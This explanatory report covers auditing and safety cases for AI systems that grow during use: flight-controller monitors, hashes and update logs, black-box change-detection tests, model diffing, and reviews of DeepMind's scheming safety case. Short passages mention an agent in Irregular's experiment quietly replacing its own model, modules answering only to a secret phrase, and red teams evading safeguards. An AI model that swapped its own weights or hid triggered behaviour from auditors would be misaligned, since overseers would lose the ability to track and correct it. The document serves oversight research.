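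Frequent interventions add computation. Lv and colleagues compared their repair method with shielding, a form of runtime assurance that corrects a controller's actions when necessary. In 200 runs of B1 with three new obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times and 97% of runs succeeded. With repair, all the runs succeeded, and computation took 96 seconds in total, compared with 573 for shielding. Shielding is better suited to obstacles that soon disappear, since a repair would then be wasted.

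### NASA's growing network

NASA used a heavily modified F-15 to test a learning flight controller with this kind of backup. According to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), the project aimed to help pilots land damaged aircraft and to develop ways to verify neural networks that learn in flight.

The first version included a network called a dynamic cell structure, which could add nodes and connections during flight. *DCS-Neural-Network Program for Aircraft Control and Testing* describes a rule that inserts nodes based on accumulated error. An older, fixed network estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls. Another program measured the actual response, and the growing network learned the difference.

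*Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes how engineers limited learning in an adaptive flight controller. They divided the work among five networks, and each learned only from measurements that passed validity tests. A file loaded before the flight set the error level at which a network would add a node. The software saved the networks regularly, and between runs engineers could reset them, restore an earlier copy or let them continue learning. In one simulated flight, a network started untrained and ended with 19 nodes and 68 connections.

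NASA flew the growing network in the summer of 2003 but didn't pass its outputs to the flight controller. Williams explains in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the aircraft only recorded them and sent them to the ground. Engineers had mistakenly trained the fixed network on data for the wrong engine nozzles and decided to leave the error in. During flight, the learning system detected a difference, and simulations suggested that its corrections would have made the aircraft easier to handle.

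Hageman and colleagues had connected the network to the controls only in a piloted simulator, where it restored accurate pitch control after they changed the simulated aircraft's aerodynamics. NASA (2003) called the flights a milestone, and Williams described flights with the network connected to the controls as a future phase.

The learning network that did affect the controls in flight, in 2006, was a second-generation design that adjusted its weights but added no nodes. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report mixed results from two pilots, who rated the aircraft from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) with simulated faults and with the network on or off. In one test, the network improved a rating from 5 to 3. In another, with part of the tail locked two degrees from its normal position, one pilot's rating for precise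 pitch control worsened from 2.5 to 6 with the network on.

### Switching the learner off

Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the second-generation network came with a proof that its weights and control errors would stay bounded. But the network ran on a single processor, and a fault there could still send the aircraft a sudden, extreme command. The engineers therefore added monitors that could return control to the conventional system.

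Their first monitor acted too late in a simulated fault. It disconnected the network when the acceleration reached 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a sideways test, the monitor never acted, because the acceleration stayed just below the monitor's limit.

The engineers then built a "floating limiter", which monitors how fast the network's commands change instead of waiting for the aircraft to react. It allows fast changes within a narrow window, which can move only slowly. If a command keeps pushing against the edge of the window, the limiter slows it down and signals the network to stop learning. If this continues for a fraction of a second, the conventional system takes over. With the limiter, the same fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. To check the limiter, the engineers simulated a fault at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second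 manoeuvre required 40 runs.

The switch back to the conventional control system also limited what NASA could test. Bomben and colleagues ruled out larger tail faults because a sudden switch might have jolted the aircraft too violently. A backup that works for a healthy aircraft may not work for a damaged one that the learner has been helping to fly.

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tried to monitor how the growing network learned. One monitor learned the range of data from normal simulated flight and flagged anything outside it. Another calculated four measures of how well the network's nodes represented its incoming data, which should fall towards zero if learning was working.

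In tests on data from an F-15 simulator, the measures from both monitors rose sharply when a tail surface jammed, then returned to near zero within about two and a half seconds. They took longer when the aircraft lost half of a wing control surface. Engineers can use these monitors to judge when to distrust the network's output, but good learning doesn't prove that the aircraft is safe. Deciding what to do with unusual data is also hard. Data from a damaged aircraft are abnormal by definition, so a filter that blocked everything unusual would block the data the network needs to learn from.

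### Harms that nobody can write down

NASA's engineers could list many of the conditions they wanted to avoid. In one test setting, the conventional system took over if the aircraft flew below 15,000 feet or above 35,000 feet, or banked more than 90 degrees. A monitor can compare sensor readings with limits like these, and a verifier can use them in a proof.

Most harms from language models have no such description. The same explanation of a toxin could help a doctor treat a patient or help someone else commit a poisoning. A barrier certificate would also need a model of what happens next, and nobody has an equation for how a person will respond to advice.

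Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied their method to language models, but they kept the models frozen and used them only to turn text into lists of numbers. A single layer, the one part that could change, then sorted online comments into hateful and not hateful. The guarantee was a minimum average accuracy on one collection of comments, so it doesn't apply to any particular comment or to text that a language model writes. If the language model grew, the lists of numbers could change and the guarantee would no longer apply.

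Runtime assurance can do more when a language model acts through software tools, because some forbidden actions are easy to define. A separate program could block every payment above $1,000, whatever modules the model had gained. But that program couldn't recognise a fraudulent email that persuades someone else to make the payment. Detecting the fraud would probably take another neural network, and its developers would have the same difficulty defining what it had to prevent.

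## Can an auditor tell that a module was added, and what it does?

An auditor who can open a system's files can find an added module in minutes. An auditor who can only send questions and read the answers has to rely on statistics, and may miss a module that affects few answers. Working out what the module does is harder in both cases, because its file contains only numbers.

### Comparing the files

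A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. Evaluators can therefore publish the hash of the model they tested, and anyone who later gets a copy of the model can check whether it matches the one they tested.

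A single hash for the whole model shows only that something changed. An auditor can learn more by hashing each table of weights separately and listing the tables' names and sizes. Suppose the tested model had 400 tables, and six months later the auditor finds 402, with the hashes of the original 400 still matching. The developer has added two tables and left the rest unchanged, as happens with a separate low-rank adapter.

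If the developer had merged the adapter into the model, the auditor would find 400 tables again, one with a new hash. An auditor who kept the tested checkpoint could subtract the old table from the new one. If the difference equals the product of two narrow tables, apart from rounding errors, an adapter probably caused it.

A matching file doesn't prove that the company is running it. A hypernetwork can also write an adapter for a single query without anyone saving the adapter. In principle, a company could attach to each answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that such proofs take several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters. Another method takes less computation but still needs the company's cooperation.

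### What an update log should hold

The files don't record why a module was added or who approved it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned while in use, so that people can later trace how its behaviour changed. A useful log entry would let an auditor reconstruct and check the change, as in this invented example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
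| Previous version | Its hash |
| Trigger | Error rate on database questions above 8% for three days |
| Data | 41,200 conversations from 2 to 5 March, with the hash of the stored collection |
| Module | Rank-16 adapter on 32 tables, 4.2 million parameters, with its hash |
| Tests | Complied with 3 of 288 harmful requests before and 5 after; coding score 61% before and 64% after |
| Approval | Name of the engineer, and the margins that the gate applied |
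| Reversal | Removing the adapter restores the previous version; checked on 6 March |

The conversations may be private, so the company can store them separately and put only their hash in the log. An auditor who later gets permission to read them can confirm that nobody has replaced them.

Each entry can also include the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who altered an entry would then have to alter every later one too, and an auditor who had kept a copy of the latest hash would notice. Someone could still leave an update out of the log, so to prevent that, the company can set up its deployment software to reject any version whose hash isn't in the log. With this check, the coding agent in Irregular's experiment could not have quietly replaced its own model, as long as it had no permission to write log entries.

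### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders usually can't see a model's files. They can send it the same question every day, but its output is partly random, so different answers don't prove that the model has changed.

Some services also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These numbers fluctuate too, because they depend slightly on which chip the computer uses and which other requests it is processing. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. Their method sends the letter "x" ten times, asking for one token in reply each time. Suppose two tokens have average log probabilities of −1.0 and −2.0 in March, and −1.1 and −2.3 in April. The averages differ by 0.1 and 0.3, so the test score is the mean difference, 0.2.

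To check whether a score of 0.2 could be due to chance, a program pools the March and April samples and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, recalculating the score each time. If only 1% of the random splits score 0.2 or more, the model has probably changed.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five open models. When they tested an altered model and an unchanged one, the altered model scored higher 91.5% of the time (chance would give 50%). A method that asks 100 algebra questions achieved 87.8%, and running it hourly would cost $332 a year, compared with 14 cents for theirs.

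A test run every hour with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore flagged only jumps to at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average when they monitored 189 commercial services for over four months. They still found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies they contacted wouldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

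Adapters were the hardest changes to detect. After 16 training steps on one small model, an adapter had changed the weights about 1,400 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. These adapters had very little training, so an adapter that clearly changes a product's behaviour would probably be easier to detect.

More basically, one prompt is enough to detect a change only if the change affects nearly every output. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. But if a router sends only chemistry questions to a new expert, the reply to "x" may stay the same. To find such a module, testers need prompts on many subjects, and even these could miss a module that responds only to a secret phrase. After a function-preserving insertion, no prompt would reveal the new module until training had changed it.

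### When only the words are visible

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through one large marketplace returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called B3IT. It looks for "border inputs", which are prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly equally likely. With randomness set to the minimum, a model nearly always gives the same first token to a given prompt, but on border inputs tiny fluctuations make it alternate between the two. A slight change in the weights makes one of them more likely, and the model then gives that token consistently.

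The program finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. It then collects 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs. Later tests need only three new replies per input.

Suppose both tokens are equally likely. An unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so one prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000. (B3IT uses a more flexible rule, which averages how far the replies to each prompt have shifted.)

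In tests on altered versions of nine open models, B3IT ranked a changed model above an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and 87% when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The next-best method that used only output text scored 61% at the same cost. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial services, B3IT found eight lasting changes. Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog, which said it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

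A change can break the ties, so testers may have to find new border inputs afterwards. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model. But for a product like Composer, which can change every five hours, detecting another change would tell an auditor little.

An auditor would find it more useful to know how much the product differs from the version that evaluators tested. The four-month study compared each day's replies with the next day's, so a model that shifted slightly every day might never have triggered an alarm. An auditor who has a copy of the tested model can compare the product with that copy instead.

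*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops such a comparison. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and many from the reference copy, scores them all, and records the rank of the service's answer. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. With 200 prompts, about 20 answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking, so 45 in the top tenth would be strong evidence of a difference. The prompts resemble ordinary requests, because a dishonest company could otherwise recognise them and send them to the approved model.

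None of these tests can identify what changed. New chips, a new instruction to the model and a new module can all shift the model's answers, so an outside auditor who detects a shift still needs the company's log to find the cause.

### Why one version number isn't enough

A name such as GPT-4-0613 identifies one fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a continuously learning model has no natural point at which it becomes a new version. It is unclear, for example, whether the version number should change after a million conversations or ten million.

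The problem is worse when each customer's assistant learns separately, because "version 5" then identifies only the model they all started from. Even if the assistants didn't learn and customers only switched 30 ready-made adapters on or off, there would be more than a billion possible combinations. Each copy needs its own identifier, such as the hash of the original model followed by the hashes of the modules added to it. To investigate a harmful answer, the company must also be able to recover the copy that gave it.

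Personal copies also weaken external tests. An auditor who opens an account gets a new copy that has not learned from any other user. That copy could match the approved model perfectly even if a customer's copy behaved quite differently after a year of use.

### Switching the module off

Once auditors have found a module, the simplest way to learn what it does is to run the same tests with it on and off. If a system completes 12% of a set of malware tasks with the module on and 3% with it off, the module accounts for nine percentage points of the score.

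Removing the module gives the clearest result when the old parts have stayed frozen, because this restores the earlier system. If developers trained the old and new parts together, the old parts may depend on the module. In that case, removing it would leave a damaged system instead of the earlier one, so auditors should also run the tests on the checkpoint saved before the module was added.

A module can also seem to do nothing because another one does the same job. If two adapters each enable a model to write malware, removing just one changes nothing, and an auditor has to remove both to see what they do. Testing every pair among 20 modules takes 190 tests, and testing larger groups takes many more. In a mixture of experts, the router sends tokens to other experts when one is removed, so the test measures both what the missing expert did and how well the others replace it.

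In a progressive network, every task has its own column of layers, and newer columns can use the results of older ones. Rusu and colleagues measured how much a new task relied on each column at each layer. In one test, they added random noise to a single layer of one column and recorded how far performance on the task fell. A large fall means that the task relies on that layer.

Their other measure doesn't require disturbing the network. It calculates how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the probability of the chosen action, squares the result, and averages it over many situations. Column k's share of the sensitivity at a layer is

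share of column k = Fₖ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_K),

where Fₖ is the total for that column's features and K is the number of columns. The features must first be on the same scale, since otherwise the units would affect the result. Suppose a small increase in an old feature affects the logarithm of the probability three times as strongly as the same increase in a new one. The squares are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the old column has 90% of the sensitivity.

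Rusu and colleagues applied this measure to versions of the video game Pong. When the picture was a mirror image of the original, the network reused the old column's visual features but had to relearn most of the last layer before the output. When the picture was zoomed in, it reused only the simplest visual features. An auditor could use the same measure to check whether a new module handles a dangerous task itself or mostly passes on what the old network already computed. Like the switch-off test, this covers only the inputs the auditor tries.

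### Comparing internal features

Model diffing compares two models' internal activity to find differences that nobody thought to test for. At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers try to break this list down into features, which are patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a mention of copyright.

A crosscoder is a separate network that learns one set of features for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and tries to rebuild them from a small number of features. If a feature helps to rebuild the activations of only one model, that model may have a concept that the other lacks. To measure this, researchers compare the feature's strength in the two models:

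R = strength in A / (strength in A + strength in B).

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it belongs to A. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, because these help with both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves some features for each model alone.

In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, their version found more of the 102 than ordinary crosscoders did. It also usually produced more false positives, which they consider acceptable in a safety audit because missing a real difference is worse. They then compared real models with different structures and found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Adjusting that feature switched the refusals on or off.

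This method suits growing systems because the two models don't need the same structure. But each crosscoder was trained on 100 million pairs of activations, which is a lot of work to repeat after every update. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find the subtle effects of narrow fine-tuning, and proposes a version designed to find them.

Other methods are simpler but require the two models to match more closely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but a new neuron has no counterpart in the original. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents a method that represents the effects of fine-tuning directly, but it works only for a model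 and its own fine-tuned variant.

Auditors can also subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves traces that people can read this way. Subtraction requires both lists of activations to have the same length. Adapters and new experts normally don't change that length, so subtraction can still work after either is added. It fails if the layer the auditor wants to compare has gained neurons.

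### Putting the difference into words

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), Goel, Kim and colleagues trained models to describe their own changes. They made 4,760 small adapters, each teaching a model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, whenever a message began with a secret code. They then trained another adapter, a describer, on 4,660 of these. With the describer attached, a changed model should name its hidden topic when someone asks what it was trained on.

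A language model graded the descriptions for the 100 remaining examples from 1 to 5, and they averaged 4.76. Guessing the topic from the changed model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, because the questions didn't include the secret trigger. The describer also scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, which never appeared in its training.

But the describer works only for the kind of change it has learned to describe. Goel and colleagues trained a second describer to summarise news that a model had learned, and found that a describer trained for either task was essentially useless for the other. An auditor would therefore have to guess what kind of change to look for. The describer must also fit the changed model's tables of weights. It worked on adapters larger than those it was trained on, but less well on one model after ordinary fine-tuning of all the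 weights. The researchers didn't test it on a model with new experts or layers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more general method, which translates activations into text. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so most of the training doesn't require correct descriptions as examples. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

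Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The descriptions also contain invented details. One might name a particular king, for example, when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. Both language models in the system start as copies of the model they describe and learn from its activations, so an auditor can't assume they will describe a new module's activity correctly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*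 (2026) investigates whether the method can describe the difference between two models without further training.

### Have the safety mechanisms survived?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking a model's refusal mechanisms after every update, which it calls "differential interpretability". An auditor might monitor 50 features, for example, instead of trying to test every possible prompt. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet, because current methods for mapping a model's features assume that the model stays fixed.

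Even a perfect map of the old features might not be enough to audit a system that adds modules. Suppose that, for some harmful request, the old network scores refusing at 5 and complying at 3, so it refuses. A new module then adds 4 to the score for complying. All 50 features are still active, and hashes prove that none of the old weights have changed, but the system now complies because that score is 7. The check would have to cover everything between those features and the answer, including modules added after researchers made the map.

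The proposal also depends on a kind of research that two leading teams have made less of a priority. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates more on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Developers can't count on having a complete explanation soon, although neither decision shows that one is impossible.

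Partial tools can still reveal things that a model's answers don't. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more important to monitor their internal activity directly.

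For refusals, an auditor can start with the simpler test of running the same harmful request with the new module off and then on. If the system refuses with it off and complies with it on, the module caused the change, and the auditor can know this without identifying any features.

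## How is a safety case kept valid while the system changes?

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the assistant cannot help a beginner make this toxin". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases and proposes templates for building them.

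A large claim in a safety case usually depends on several smaller ones, so a full case looks like a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. When the system changes, a developer can find the evidence that no longer applies and trace upwards to the claims it supported. This works only if the case records which claims depend on which evidence.

### Why the case for an aircraft can stay the same

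Engineers build an aircraft's control system to a precise specification. They look for hazards with methods such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the component failures that could cause it. The system gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so if it passes a test today, it should pass the same test tomorrow. Lee and colleagues explain that once engineers have validated the system, the safety case needs little revision until the next design change or certification cycle.

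AI developers discover many of a model's abilities by testing it after training, instead of specifying them in advance. They often have no correct answers to check the system against, so they compare it with people or an older program. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on its prompts and tools. These factors make a safety case hard to write, but a finished one goes out of date because the system keeps changing. A company that builds on another company's model may not know that the model has changed.

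Lee and colleagues offer a template for this problem, in which the main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim by showing that it followed a set procedure for changes, that the new version isn't significantly worse than an earlier version or another system on safety tests, and that live measurements are within limits set in advance. Records must also show that someone approved the revised case.

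The comparison between versions is the weakest part. If each update has to match only the version before it, small losses can add up, as they did in the medical software example. A test with too few requests can also miss a real loss. If a system goes from complying with 3 of 288 harmful requests to complying with 8 of 288, the difference is not significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, although the rate has more than doubled. A safer rule would require evidence that the total loss since the original version is below a set margin.

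The template is also untried. Lee and colleagues used a different template in their case study, which covered a system that replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders.

### Adding an expert to a finished case

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant to laboratories, and the developer's safety case claims that the assistant can't give a beginner serious help with making a certain toxin. The developer treats this claim as true if the assistant succeeds at no more than 30% of a set of difficult tasks. The assistant succeeds at 12%, and at 19% after specialists spend six weeks trying to draw out hidden ability with better prompts, software tools and extra training. The developer also removed material about the toxin from the training data, accepts only verified laboratories as customers, and filters the assistant's answers.

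The developer then adds an expert trained on customers' laboratory data, including notes on failed experiments and how staff fixed them. All the old weights stay frozen.

| Claim in the safety case | Status with the new expert | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks cover the steps that stop beginners | Stands | The steps depend on the toxin and on what beginners know |
| Only verified laboratories have accounts | Stands | The sign-up process is the same |
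| The assistant can't operate laboratory equipment | Stands | Its permissions are the same |
| The filter blocks answers about the toxin | Needs new tests | The expert may phrase answers in ways the filter misses |
| The assistant succeeds at 12% of the tasks | Needs new tests | The score describes the old system |
| Specialists can't raise its score above 30% | Needs new tests | The larger network may learn more from the same extra training |
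| The training data contained nothing about the toxin | Falls | Nobody removed such material from the customers' data |
| The system in use is the one that evaluators tested | Falls | The system now has an extra module |

The safety case no longer supports its main claim, though the claim may still be true. Because the old weights are frozen, the developer can switch off the added expert and keep relying on the original case during the new tests.

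If the new system succeeds at 15% of the tasks and specialists can raise this only to 22%, the developer can restore the main claim. It would have to describe the new system and either remove the claim about training data or check the customers' data and restore that claim too. But if specialists reach 34%, the main claim is false by the developer's own definition, and the developer must remove the expert or argue that safeguards keep the risk low even though the assistant could help.

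That second argument relies much more on the filter. When the assistant couldn't give serious help anyway, 300 test requests without a failure might have been enough, but the developer might need 30,000 if the filter becomes the main protection. So a claim that "stands" can need stronger evidence if other parts of the case have failed.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

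*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an examination of this argument. Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They first read the case separately so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then checked its logic, modelled the system, traced possible routes to severe harm and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the case.

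The reviewers couldn't tell exactly what system the case covered. "AI model" might mean only the language model or also include the memory, tools and safeguards around it. "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers modelled the system as 11 components, of which DeepMind had tested only the language model. The case also didn't explain what happens when DeepMind updates the model. Without a defined boundary, nobody can tell whether the case covers an added module or memory store.

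Barrett and colleagues also found that DeepMind didn't properly account for residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. DeepMind listed several ways its argument could fail but didn't estimate how likely they were or explain why the risk was acceptable. With such an estimate, a developer could work out how much a new module adds to the risk and whether the total is still acceptable.

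The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also disputed that severe harm requires stealth, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone hiding anything. They cited the same incident to show why evidence about one version doesn't guarantee the safety of the next.

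DeepMind expected its case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit isn't tied to any measurable criterion. It would cover a successor released after three months with a new memory system and much greater ability, but not an almost identical one released after five. Developers also work to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind says its model lacks, such as planning and awareness of its situation, because they make a model more useful. A system that learns from its users might gain those abilities without anyone intending it.

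The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers judged the safety case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although they weren't sure DeepMind had used it that way. They also say the case's gaps reflect the state of the field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly finds that safety cases about AI alignment differ significantly from established practice in other industries. But the objection to the four-month limit applies whatever the case was for, because anyone relying on the case needs to know when to stop relying on it.

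### Limits for a system that grows

Barrett and colleagues ask developers to state validity boundaries, the conditions under which a safety case stops holding, in terms of the model's version, its capabilities and the setting in which people use it. They also ask for re-evaluation triggers, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider deployment or new information about threats.

A trigger could start a review while the system stays in use, whereas crossing a boundary would mean that the case no longer justifies using the system. The developer would then return to a version that the case covers.

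If every update triggered a review like the one DeepMind's safety case went through, a product that changes every five hours would change more than 400 times before the first review ended. A growing system therefore needs limits that software can check automatically. The numbers in this table are illustrations, and a developer would have to set real ones by letting copies of the system grow and testing them.

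| Measurement | Trigger for a review | Validity boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters added since the tested version, including any later merged | 0.1% of the original number | 2% |
| Share of test requests on dangerous subjects that use a new module | 1% | 10% |
| Rise in compliance with harmful requests since the tested version | 1 percentage point | 3 points |
| Success on dangerous tasks | 20% | 30% |
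| Time since the last full evaluation | 3 months | 6 months |
| Users and tools | A new type of customer | A tool that the case rules out |

Counting added parameters is easy and detects a function-preserving insertion before the outputs change, but the count is a poor measure of a module's effects. The count also has to be cumulative, so that merging an adapter doesn't hide the growth.

Traffic is more informative, as long as developers measure it on the relevant requests. The laboratory expert might handle only 0.3% of all requests but 60% of those about toxins, so a limit of 1% on overall traffic would miss it. Measuring traffic is useless for an ordinary low-rank adapter because it processes every request from the start.

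Distance from the tested checkpoint is harder to define. The table measures it by compliance with harmful requests, because that matters to the safety case. Another option is to calculate D, the measure of routing drift, from the probabilities of different outputs instead of the experts' shares, but D can then be larger for an unimportant change than for an important one. If the tested version complied with a harmful request 1% of the time and the current one does so 5% of the time, D is about 0.025. If the tested version began its answer to a harmless question with "Yes" half the time and "Sure" half the time, and the current version uses "Yes" 70% of the time, D is about 0.087.

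If the laboratory expert module added 2 billion parameters to a 40-billion-parameter model, the model would grow by 5%, exceeding the 2% boundary. The developer would need a new safety case before switching the module on.

### Connecting claims to live measurements

A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements that software keeps updating. In a proposal described by Lee and colleagues, Cârlan and others call these measurements Safety Performance Indicators. For the laboratory assistant, one claim might be that the filter misses fewer than 0.1% of the answers it should block. Staff would check a sample of answers each week. If the share of misses went above the limit, software would mark that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported.

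A pass-or-fail result can hide how much evidence supports it. Finding no misses in 10,000 checks is much stronger evidence than finding none in 100, but an indicator that only turns green or red looks the same in both cases. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors usually give pass-or-fail signals and don't quantify the probability of failure.

Live measurements are also weak evidence that a system *cannot* do something. If no customer asks for help with the toxin, the logs will contain no successful attempts even if the new expert is very good at it. The developer still has to test a copy of the system on dangerous tasks.

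*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a dynamic safety case for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could already help with something dangerous. A red team is paid to get around the safeguards and measures how long this takes. An "uplift model" then combines the result with estimates of how much time people would spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed. The red team keeps testing after release, so the developer gets regular risk estimates.

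The case requires the developer to forecast the risk a month ahead and to be able to correct the deployment within that month. If the forecast risk gets too close to the limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access. Clymer and colleagues chose a month only as an example of how long a correction might take.

The developer retrains the assistant every 24 hours to resist newly discovered attacks, so the case already allows for changing weights. But adding a module could raise the risk without making the safeguards any easier to evade. In a simplified example, suppose a beginner needs 300 hours to make the toxin with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards adds 200 hours. If 50 people a year would spend 300 hours but only 5 would spend 500, the safeguards prevent 90% of the attempts. If a new expert module then reduces the 300 hours to 100, the total falls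 from 500 hours to 300, and 50 people a year would make the attempt even though evading the safeguards still takes 200 hours.

The red team would still report that evading the safeguards takes 200 hours. Its graders might also miss the difference, because they score each answer relative to what the unprotected assistant would have given, and the score stays the same if both improve equally. The developer would have to retest the unprotected assistant after every addition and update the uplift model.

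Few people have tried dynamic cases on real systems. Lee and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated the approach of Cârlan and others on a template about cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer. Medicine has some of the parts that a dynamic case needs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a programme that monitors medical imaging software at several healthcare facilities, where experts review the results and follow up problems. It also reports work on linking monitoring to certification, so that a change in conditions can prompt a new safety evaluation.

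It is less clear whether software can safely renew a safety case by itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) surveys systems that learn to predict the effects of actions, such as those that control robots. It finds little direct evidence on automatically recertifying such systems as they are continuously updated, and warns that a system can adapt successfully and still become unsafe.

### When developers reassess their own models

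Leading developers publish frameworks for assessing severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and only if DeepMind believes these changes could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

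To decide this, DeepMind examines various checkpoints after each completed round of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. It considers the model's size, origin, types of input and output, and scores on general tests. Structural growth could count because it changes the model's size. But a system that learns continuously has no obvious point where a round of training ends, and general tests might miss the laboratory expert's narrow improvement. DeepMind says it may also run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities at this stage, but doesn't promise to.

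Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on scheduled reports. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For models used only inside the company, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of finding that certain risks significantly exceed those it has analysed.

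Adding parameters doesn't in itself trigger a new analysis. The laboratory expert probably wouldn't make a model significantly more capable overall, so its effects might not be covered until the next regular report. Each report covers models up to a date that can be 30 days before publication, so a module added just after that date could go almost seven months before a report had to cover it. Anthropic could publish an analysis sooner, but the policy wouldn't require one unless the company judged that the model or its risks had changed significantly.

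Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised as numbered claims with supporting arguments, much like a safety case. It lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In a system that grows during use, such a change could happen between reports.

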